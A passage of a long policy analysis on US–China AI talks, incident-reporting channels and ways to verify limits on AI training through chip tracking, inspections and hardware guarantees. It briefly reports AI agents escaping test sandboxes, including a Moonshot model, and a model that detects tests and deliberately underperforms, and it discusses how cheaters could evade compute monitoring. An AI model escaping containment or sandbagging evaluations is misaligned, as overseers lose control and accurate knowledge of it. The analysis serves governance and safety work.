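Both sides called the Geneva talks "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in China Daily. But they had come for different reasons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The American delegation, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a specialised way to manage AI risks. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done. After senior officials met that August, a Chinese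 press release pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but the two governments held none before Biden left office.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is unusually clear, and both governments published it. But it is narrow, covering only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still analyse warning data or advise the people who decide. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that the two countries should look for red lines both can accept.

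After the Beijing summit in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington publicized deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) bases that relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", while Chinese statements add "respect", which could cover many Chinese complaints about American policy.

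Bessent and He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic policy, held the September talks on AI alongside their trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchange candid, in-depth and constructive. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although China Daily had said the same of the Geneva talks. Security officials and diplomats led the American side in 2024, but the Treasury secretary now leads it. Because the same negotiators are handling AI, tariffs and chip sales, either government may be tempted to trade a concession on one for a concession on another.

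### Where the two governments' texts differ

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical passages about AI that the two governments published after the Washington summit. Both promise a channel for incidents. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text announces an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November 2026".

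*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese passage uses only "AI". The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful when only one government announces an agreement.

The most important claim about the Shenzhen meeting comes from one government. The day after, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The first commitment would cover a drone choosing one target, but the second might be met if a general approved a campaign and left every later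 choice to machines.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the state news agency Xinhua's account, which doesn't mention a military agreement. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

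Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it fits his public position. But it would be hard to hold China to a rule it has not published. The Lima statement covers far less but is more useful as a commitment because both governments issued it.

### The November session and the Miami summit

The dialogue was due to meet again in November, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had met. On October 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, spokesperson Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department. On November 10, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Five days after that summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as planned for November.

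The governments may have met privately or counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. If they simply missed the date, the delay matters because they had left the details for that session. Chinese officials told Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state television account, that there had been too little time in September to settle specific problems, according to its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

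Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists innovation through technology, including support for "super intelligence", as one of the summit's three themes. That theme is about promoting AI as a source of growth, and no public agenda commits the leaders to discuss limits on AI.

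The leaders' private meeting may matter more. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the United States had stripped down the G20 agenda and presented the summit as a setting for that meeting. But tariffs will leave less time for AI, since the two countries' trade truce expires on January 10.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American company and begin breaking into computers in China. Officials in Beijing see an attack coming from the United States and have to decide whether someone ordered it. A channel is meant to help them before they retaliate. It would probably work like this:

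1. The company discovers the escape and tells its own government.
2. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report.
3. A designated American contact tells a Chinese counterpart what has happened and what the company is doing about it.
4. Chinese officials compare the warning with their own evidence, alert the organisations at risk and decide how to respond.

A Tsinghua scholar whose views appear in AI Safety in China warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. Sun told Lim and Kok that contact points, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents would help each side work out early in a crisis what had happened and what the other side intended.

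The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify. Bessent first spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, but the September texts refer only to SI or AI incidents.

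Recent accidents show why the threshold matters. The German Marshall Fund lists breakouts in the summer of 2026 involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. After an escape like Kimi K3's from the British sandbox, it isn't obvious whether China should send the warning because Moonshot, a Chinese company, built the model, or Britain should because its institute was running it. Open-weight models make this harder, because if an American criminal downloads a Moonshot model and loses control of it, Moonshot may know nothing about the incident.

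Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan also lacked a key element, private-sector involvement. A government cannot pass on a warning that a company has kept to itself, and a company may fear that reporting an accident will bring an investigation or help its competitors.

Staffing may decide whether the channel works in an emergency. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The new channel would do no better if the person answering had to wait for permission to speak. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They have not explained whether they would use the military line, the AI channel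 or both to discuss an AI accident that looked like a military attack.

Yuyuan Tantian proposes that the governments agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one of them fails to report. It also calls for them to first agree on definitions of "major risk" and "serious loss of control", since they cannot apply a shared threshold if they define the danger differently.

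A government could lie even over a well-run channel. It might report a cyberattack it had launched as an accident, for example, to delay retaliation. The other government would need a way to check the story, such as technical records from the company, and those records might expose trade or military secrets.

### Why distrust favours small measures

An incident channel needs much less trust than a limit on development, because a country loses little if the other side fails to use it. Suppose a government values no warnings at 2 (P), warnings from both sides at 3 (R), and receiving warnings without sending any at 2.7 (T). It values sending warnings without receiving any at 1.9 (S), because it has embarrassed itself a little. The trust threshold is then 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.25. The threshold was about 0.63 in the earlier example, where a country that held back alone would be left badly behind.

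The numbers are illustrative. The channel could fail if reporting an accident would reveal a secret model, because T might then rise above 3 and the government would stay silent however much it trusted the other side. The channel therefore suits accidents that the other country would soon notice anyway, and is least likely to carry reports of accidents in hidden laboratories.

Sun says the emergency channel requires the two countries to recognise shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Chen thinks the substance of the wider talks will come "only after mutual trust is built". Both may be right, because Sun is talking about an emergency line and Chen about subjects such as AI weapons and distillation. The Tsinghua scholar in AI Safety in China calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps, including exchanges on safety testing, practice exercises and common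 terms.

The official American agenda is equally narrow. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. Both countries could do these things without slowing their AI development.

China has avoided committing to more. On December 8, a reporter asked Mao whether China would join the kind of global, verifiable pause that Amodei had said everyone should act on if it became possible. In the reply published in Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), she neither accepted nor rejected the idea. She said that AI needed timely measures to prevent loss of control, and that China supported work on a global framework through the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. China has many potential allies at the United Nations, but Trump had just denounced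 global control of AI there. Each government can therefore support some form of AI safety in a setting the other dislikes.

### The chip restrictions before Shenzhen

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also covered chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Xi had made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September.

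American officials have their own reasons for distrust. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless". After Shenzhen, Bessent said a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

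The chip restrictions are weak evidence of whether Washington cares about safety. A government might impose them because it feared reckless Chinese development or because it only wanted to dominate. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States is serious about safety, and that 70% of serious governments and 90% of unserious ones would restrict chips. The restrictions should lower the analyst's estimate only to 34%.

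The restrictions do more damage to what China can expect from an agreement. If Washington keeps tightening controls while it talks, Beijing has less reason to think that holding back would earn it better treatment. A few days before the restrictions, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had already complained that America's words and actions did not match, because it promoted AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. The editorial still supported the dialogue.

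The Shenzhen meeting also went ahead on friendly terms. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the two leaders hugging at the airport. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. That is plausible for a rule against fully autonomous war, which both countries can want for their own safety. A limit on AI training would be much harder to protect from a dispute over chips, because chips determine how fast each side could restart.

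### Conversations between experts

Unofficial meetings, often called Track Two dialogues, let people such as scholars, company staff and retired officers discuss subjects that their governments are not ready to negotiate. Sun thinks these meetings can keep discussion of military risks going and build a consensus that official negotiators can later use.

One such meeting ended in October 2025, on the day Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In a statement published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), American and Chinese experts on the digital economy agreed that AI was a core source of future economic competitiveness and that it posed systemic risks no country could handle alone. They left their governments to decide how to balance competition and cooperation.

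Experts can speak more freely because they cannot commit their countries, but this also limits what they can achieve. Their suggestions now overlap with the official agenda on model testing and incident warnings, though this doesn't prove officials got the ideas from them. Yuyuan Tantian also spoke to Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, who suggested that California could move first and build trust while Washington moved slowly. California can regulate companies there, but it cannot make commitments for the American armed forces or lift export controls.

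### Whether talking builds trust

Former American officials have defended the talks mainly as a matter of self-interest. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, says that dialogue gives Washington "visibility" into where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. Without it, she says, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

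That is a good argument to make in Washington, but it could confirm Beijing's fears. If American officials hope to find weaknesses they can exploit, Chinese officials have reason to send people who know little or reveal little. The Americans have the same reason to be guarded if Chinese officials are looking for weaknesses. A laboratory that explains how it tests for deception also reveals something about which deceptions it would miss.

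The Carnegie Endowment's idea of "safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own reasons and learns from the other, depends less on goodwill. A government could use a better safety test even if it distrusted the people who invented it. Exchanges on safety methods are therefore worthwhile, but they don't give either country a reason to believe the other will slow down.

Sceptics can point to the record of recent engagement between the two countries, which the German Marshall Fund says has produced little except frustration, though it supports new channels. Before the Washington summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, advised the United States to use it to check whether China had kept its earlier commitments, and to make no strategic concessions. That advice guards against the possibility that Beijing uses talks to win concessions without changing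 its own plans.

Talks could also help both governments put off a decision. When Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave AI where it was, he may have misrepresented Xi, but neither leader had offered a limit that would slow his own country. Talks let each government claim to be managing the risk without accepting such a limit. Advocates of a slowdown should therefore not count meetings as progress.

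The accusation of delay would be more serious if either country had slowed its AI development in return for talks. Neither has, so sceptics who want to keep racing have lost very little from the talks. The main danger is that voters and officials will worry too little because they think the two governments have the problem under control.

By Trager's reasoning, admissions of accidents are believable, so the new channel could build the kind of trust that matters when a country decides whether to hold back. If China or the United States promptly reported an accident that the other could not have discovered alone, it would give up some secrecy and pride, which an insincere government would rarely do. The other side would learn more from one such warning than from another summit statement.

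## How compliance could be checked when trust is low

A limit on AI training needs far more trust than an incident channel, unless each government has a good chance of catching the other cheating in time. The United States and China have never inspected each other's AI data centres, so the evidence on what would work comes from engineering studies, small trials and older arms-control treaties.

### What inspectors would have to establish

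Suppose the two countries agreed to cap the size of training runs and to test every large model for dangerous abilities before deploying it widely. Each would then need evidence for three claims about the other.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Who could gather it |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs stay within the limit | Logs of what chips did, readings from network and power meters, repeats of parts of the training | Inspectors with access to data centres |
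| Developers ran the required safety tests | A digital fingerprint of the tested model, test records, a repeat of the tests | Outside testers, or inspectors who watch the developer's own tests |
| No large undeclared site exists | Chip production and sales records, satellite images, electricity use, reports from insiders | Intelligence agencies, chipmakers, electricity companies, independent researchers |

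*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a violator needs only one gap. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, a violator would choose a hidden site, and the real chance of detection would be about 30%. The paper therefore proposes six layers of checking, each of which could in principle cover every claim: security features inside chips, devices that tap data-centre networks, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All six concern work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and smaller projects could escape most of them.

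Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how feasible each method is and how long it would take to prepare. They assumed a rival government would be willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

| Method | Feasibility | Preparation time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year | Older chips may be missing from it |
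| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year | AI sites can look like other industrial buildings |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year | The host must let inspectors in |
| Slow links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | New training methods may work over slow links |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Chips that report their location | High | 2–4 years | A state might extract a chip's secret key |
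| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years | It needs a computer that both sides trust |
| Proving that the tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years | Current chips may not be secure enough |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Medium | 2–5 years | They need new hardware that both sides trust |

These estimates date from November 2024. They assume that someone does the research and builds the equipment, so two years of waiting alone do not shorten them.

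### Finding the chips

Each country would first declare its AI chips, their owners and the data centres that house them. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, check a random sample of chips against the declaration, and install cameras and gate controls so that nobody could move chips elsewhere unnoticed. The START nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for similar continuous monitoring at the gates of weapons facilities.

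New chips are comparatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could track each chip from those few factories to its data centre.

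Older chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. The facilities Epoch AI had located held only 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large ones.

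Satellites can search for hidden sites without the other country's permission. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, though the test included only four. Below that size, sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings.

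Electricity records can also reveal a hidden data centre, because data centres draw steady power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants do too, so a suspicious reading would justify requesting an inspection but would not prove cheating. A foreign government would need the electricity company's help to get the records.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide sites. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think a site at the upper end would be hard to conceal. Their estimate that sites are detectable from 10,000 chips is based on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

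A chip could also help show where it is by answering a message from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as new but not invasive, unlike on-site inspection, which is well established. It suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for wider agreements. They could test the technology, but Beijing would first encounter it as a way to enforce American chip restrictions, which is a poor way to build trust in a device that both sides would need to trust.

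### Finding out what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors need to know how a site uses its chips as well as where they are. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, including the model involved and the hours used. Auditors could then see what share of computing power went to developing new capabilities. In the paper's example, that share is 66% without pacing and 20% with it.

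Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise their work. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which is still 60,000 chips out of a million.

Inspectors could test a log by repeating some of the work in it:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used.
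2. It gives these records to a computer that both countries guard.
3. The computer picks random stretches of the training and runs them again.
4. It reports only whether the results match.

If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false stretch about 95% of the time. The sample would help only if the computer could recognise a false record, and researchers have found that some forged records can pass simple tests. Repeating the declared work also would not detect undeclared work on the same chips. Training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) might use 1.5 times as many. A dishonest developer could try to hide other work in that margin.

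Network and power monitoring could help detect undeclared work. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analysts check whether it fits the declared work. A power meter can show that chips are using more electricity than that work needs. Both could monitor existing chips from outside, although Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough taps would require redesigned networking equipment. Power readings are less precise, and a government could disguise training by running it less efficiently.

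*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes recording traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The recording would give inspectors raw evidence about how the site used its computing power, but they would still need other methods to judge whether the work was allowed.

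A simpler idea is to make large training runs impractical. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data when thousands of them train a model together, but not when they answer text questions. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Cameras and physical inspections would confirm that nobody had rewired the links, and no foreigner would need to read any code. Scher and Thiergart regard this as one of the best options if governments need verification soon. However, it might block permitted work with images or video, and engineers keep finding ways to train over slower links.

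### How hardware-enabled guarantees would work

A hardware-enabled guarantee moves part of the inspection into the machine. Aarne and Petrie's proposed agreements, in which chips either report violations or block them, depend on devices of this kind. In the version that may be quickest to build, engineers place a small secure processor next to an AI chip or server and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure. It would work roughly like this:

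1. Both countries examine the design and agree on the rules that the processor will apply.
2. The processor monitors the AI chip's activity, for example by recording parts of its memory or controlling which other chips it can communicate with.
3. It compares that activity with the declared work or the agreed rules.
4. It then signs a short report with a secret digital key, or stops the chip from continuing, depending on the agreement.
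5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device disables or destroys the chip.

The device could also require a licence that expires. A regulator would renew the licence only if the owner had complied, so inspectors might not need to know where every chip was. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Building the same protection into new AI chips might take three to five years.

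Security is the main obstacle. Baker and colleagues describe the record of secure hardware as mixed at best. In 2020, researchers broke an Intel security module with a high certification. A flaw in a chip's physical design usually lasts as long as the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A device separate from the chip is easier to replace, and its makers can put security ahead of speed.

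Each government would also fear that the other had hidden a spying function in the device. They could agree on a simple public design and take apart a random sample of devices to look for additions. If the device can also stop chips, whoever controls the licences could shut down the other country's AI. Requiring both governments to approve a shutdown would prevent that, but a government that broke the agreement could then block the shutdown meant to punish it.

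### Checking safety tests

If a rule requires safety tests, a developer might test one model and use another. Software can guard against this by calculating a short code from a model's parameters and program. Any change to the model changes the code, so matching codes show that the tested model is the one in use. A feature called confidential computing could let a tester run agreed questions on a model while hiding the parameters from the tester and the questions from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a small project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

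In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips would protect such secrets from a determined government. Until better chips are ready, inspectors could sit with the developer's staff and watch the tests. They would learn more than they could from a code, but they might also learn things the developer wanted to keep secret.

Open-weight models can be checked without any of this. American and British institutes have already downloaded Chinese models and tested them without asking Beijing, so Washington can check much of China's public output today. Chinese testers cannot download closed American models, so Beijing would need American cooperation to check them. Neither government can test models that the other country has not released.

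Even a perfect verification procedure would prove only that a test took place. Testers may fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and a model that detects the test may deliberately perform badly. An agreement that required tests could therefore be easier to check than one that required safe models.

### People and intelligence agencies

Large projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who build and maintain data centres. If each member of a secret project had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project with 300 people would have a 78% chance of exposure, and one with 30 people would have a 14% chance.

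In practice, the chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. A whistleblower programme would need regular private contact with inspectors, a reporting channel that could survive state surveillance, and a promise of asylum. Interviews could also reveal inconsistencies between the accounts of people trying to tell the same false story. Neither method needs new technology, but both become weaker as AI takes over the work of building AI and projects need fewer people.

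Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the rival's permission. They can recruit sources, intercept communications and compare what they learn with satellite images. Their findings are hard to share, though, because an agency may lose its source if it reveals how it found a secret site, and may not persuade other countries if it doesn't. The rival may also object that an agreement meant to reduce suspicion has become a reason for more spying.

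### A hidden run of 10^26 operations

Suppose two countries prohibit training runs above 10^26 operations, and one of them has an undeclared site with 10,000 chips. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an H100 in training. The site therefore performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach the limit. With 100,000 chips, it would take about 29 days.

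The smaller site is harder to see, but it must stay hidden for most of a year, which gives its staff more time to talk and analysts more time to study electricity records and satellite images. Inspectors who followed up suspicious sites every three months might reach the larger site after the run had finished, even though it is easier to see. A government that used 60,000 chips hidden in the 6% margin of a million-chip fleet would need about 48 days and no secret building.

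The table applies the same arithmetic to other limits.

| Limit in operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 79 years | 7.9 years | 290 days |
| 10^26 | 7.9 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 | 290 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^24 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |

A site that satellites would probably miss cannot quickly break a limit of 10^26, but a site of 1,000 chips could break a limit of 10^25 in less than a year. Inspectors would therefore have to find smaller sites if the limit were lower.

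### Frontier models below the limit

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. A country could have trained those models without breaking a limit of 10^26.

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that recent gains had come largely from better algorithms, and that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. This expectation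 makes the recommendation more believable, although it also advertises Anthropic's efficiency.

In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, the proposed pause that Gan modelled, assumes inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use new algorithms. If smaller clusters are enough, secret projects are easier, and another commenter concluded that the pause could not last as long.

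A third commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less pessimistic. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the most powerful ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. The important quantity for an agreement is how much compute a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows. Better algorithms keep reducing that amount, so any fixed limit will eventually permit models as capable as those it once prohibited.

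Lowering the limit to 10^25 would cover more models, but a hidden site of 10,000 chips could then break it in 29 days instead of 290. An alternative is to limit what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that include one on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Under his proposal, companies would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

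Kaplan values pretraining loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so a model could become much more capable while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Loss would also be harder for a rival to check than the number of chips at a site, which satellite images can help estimate. To measure loss, an inspector must run the model and be sure it is the right one.

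### Transparency and security

Closer checks give stronger evidence of compliance but reveal more about the state being checked. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it makes the state easier to attack or defeat. Sometimes no method meets both conditions, so two states that would each prefer an agreement keep arming.

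AI makes the trade-off severe, because the evidence of compliance can be as valuable as the thing the agreement restricts. Anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model, whereas an inspector can count missile launchers without acquiring a missile. A list of data centres is less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that it could help an enemy choose targets, but that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centres apart from military installations, so that inspecting the data centres does not expose the installations.

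Inspectors could also ask for less information. A guarded computer might receive a complete model but release only "pass" or "fail". One hundred such answers contain at most 100 bits, far too little to reconstruct a model. The inspecting country would supply and protect the computer, and the country being inspected would control what left the room, so neither would have to trust the other with both jobs.

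The superpowers solved a similar problem for nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until 1990, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately from far away. They wanted to lay a cable in a hole near the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviet Union preferred distant seismic measurements. Both countries had reason to worry that instruments close to a bomb would reveal its design.

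In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods at each other's test sites. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. They had agreed on the equipment and procedures beforehand, so each side could learn the size of the explosion without learning how the other built its bombs. The two countries signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

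Countries could do something similar for AI. Each could let the other install meters at one of its data centres, then run a training job that contained no secrets and see how accurately the visitors estimated its size. This would test the equipment and give inspectors practice, at little risk to either side. It would not solve the whole problem, because a secret training run may give no signal outside its building, whereas a large nuclear explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres.

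### Who would inspect

Rivals have the strongest motive to find violations and the skills to recognise them. They also have the strongest motive to spy, and perhaps to exaggerate what they find. American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's nuclear forces directly, always with escorts from the host country. Smaller states could rely to some extent on similar inspections between the United States and China, since each would want to expose the other's cheating.

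Inspectors from a neutral state would have less reason to steal secrets than a rival's inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that neutral inspectors could live at a site and have limited contact with home. But most neutral countries have few people who understand the most advanced AI systems, and both powers could pressure a small state.

An international body would look fairer to the rest of the world. The closest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites in many countries. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself. It also leaves punishment to others, mainly the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action.

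Company auditors could provide some experience before official inspections begin. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let its outside evaluators monitor these measures. Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators invited by an American company, but official inspectors could later include the same measures in their checks.

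Inspectors would need a way to handle false alarms. Suppose they check 1,000 sites, one of which is cheating. They have an 80% chance of catching the cheating site and a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting each honest one. They should expect about ten false alarms, so any one alarm has only a 7% chance of being real. A government that resumed racing after the first alarm would probably be punishing an honest rival. Baker and colleagues recommend gradual responses, starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of the site and partial penalties. A 29-day training run is too short for these steps.

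### The proposed treaty against premature superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a strict agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that would stop development until people could continue it safely, perhaps for decades. Its rules would depend on the size of a training run:

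- Up to 10^22 operations, developers would need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10^24, training would be illegal.

The upper limit is about a quarter of the computing power DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan also limits later training of an existing model to 10^23 operations, because such training can add abilities at much lower cost.

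To enforce these rules, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and move them into monitored data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside these centres. At the speed used in the training example, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22. A hidden group of that size could therefore easily break the 10^22 limit, but not the most important limit of 10^24.

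Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. As the chips' built-in security features improved, the coalition could allow more uses with fewer inspections. The United States and China would sit on an executive council. Each could carry out its own checks as well as rely on a shared technical body, which suits governments that do not trust each other or an international agency.

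The plan also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on training obsolete. Research is much harder to monitor than chips, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could examine training data and the work on declared chips for signs of forbidden methods. This would keep new algorithms out of the largest data centres, but it would not stop a country from developing and using them at small secret sites.

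Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though they admit the political will does not exist. Koopmanschap and Barten give a reason to doubt that it would be sufficient. They expect inspectors to be able to control known chips and track new ones, but with a limit of 10^24, 1,000 hidden chips could finish a prohibited run in a month, and satellites are unlikely to find a site that small. The plan therefore depends on locating nearly all existing chips through sales records, informants and intelligence. Its supporters can reply that one illegal run at 10^24 would produce a model well short of superintelligence. That is probably true today, but would be less certain after several years of secret research.

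### Which limits could be checked today

Some limits need only access and political will, while others depend on technology that nobody has finished.

| Limit | Could inspectors check it in late 2026? |
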